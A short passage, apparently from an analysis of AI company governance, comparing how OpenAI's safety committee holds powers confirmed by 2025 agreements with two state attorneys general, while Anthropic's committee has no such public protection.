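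The two options also overlap, because OpenAI's committee owes part of its strength to public officials. Kolter told O'Brien that the 2025 agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Before then, the board had granted those powers and could presumably have withdrawn them. To withdraw them now, OpenAI would have to break a promise to two state attorneys general. No public agreement of that kind protects Anthropic's committee, so its directors should find out who could take their powers away, and how quickly.
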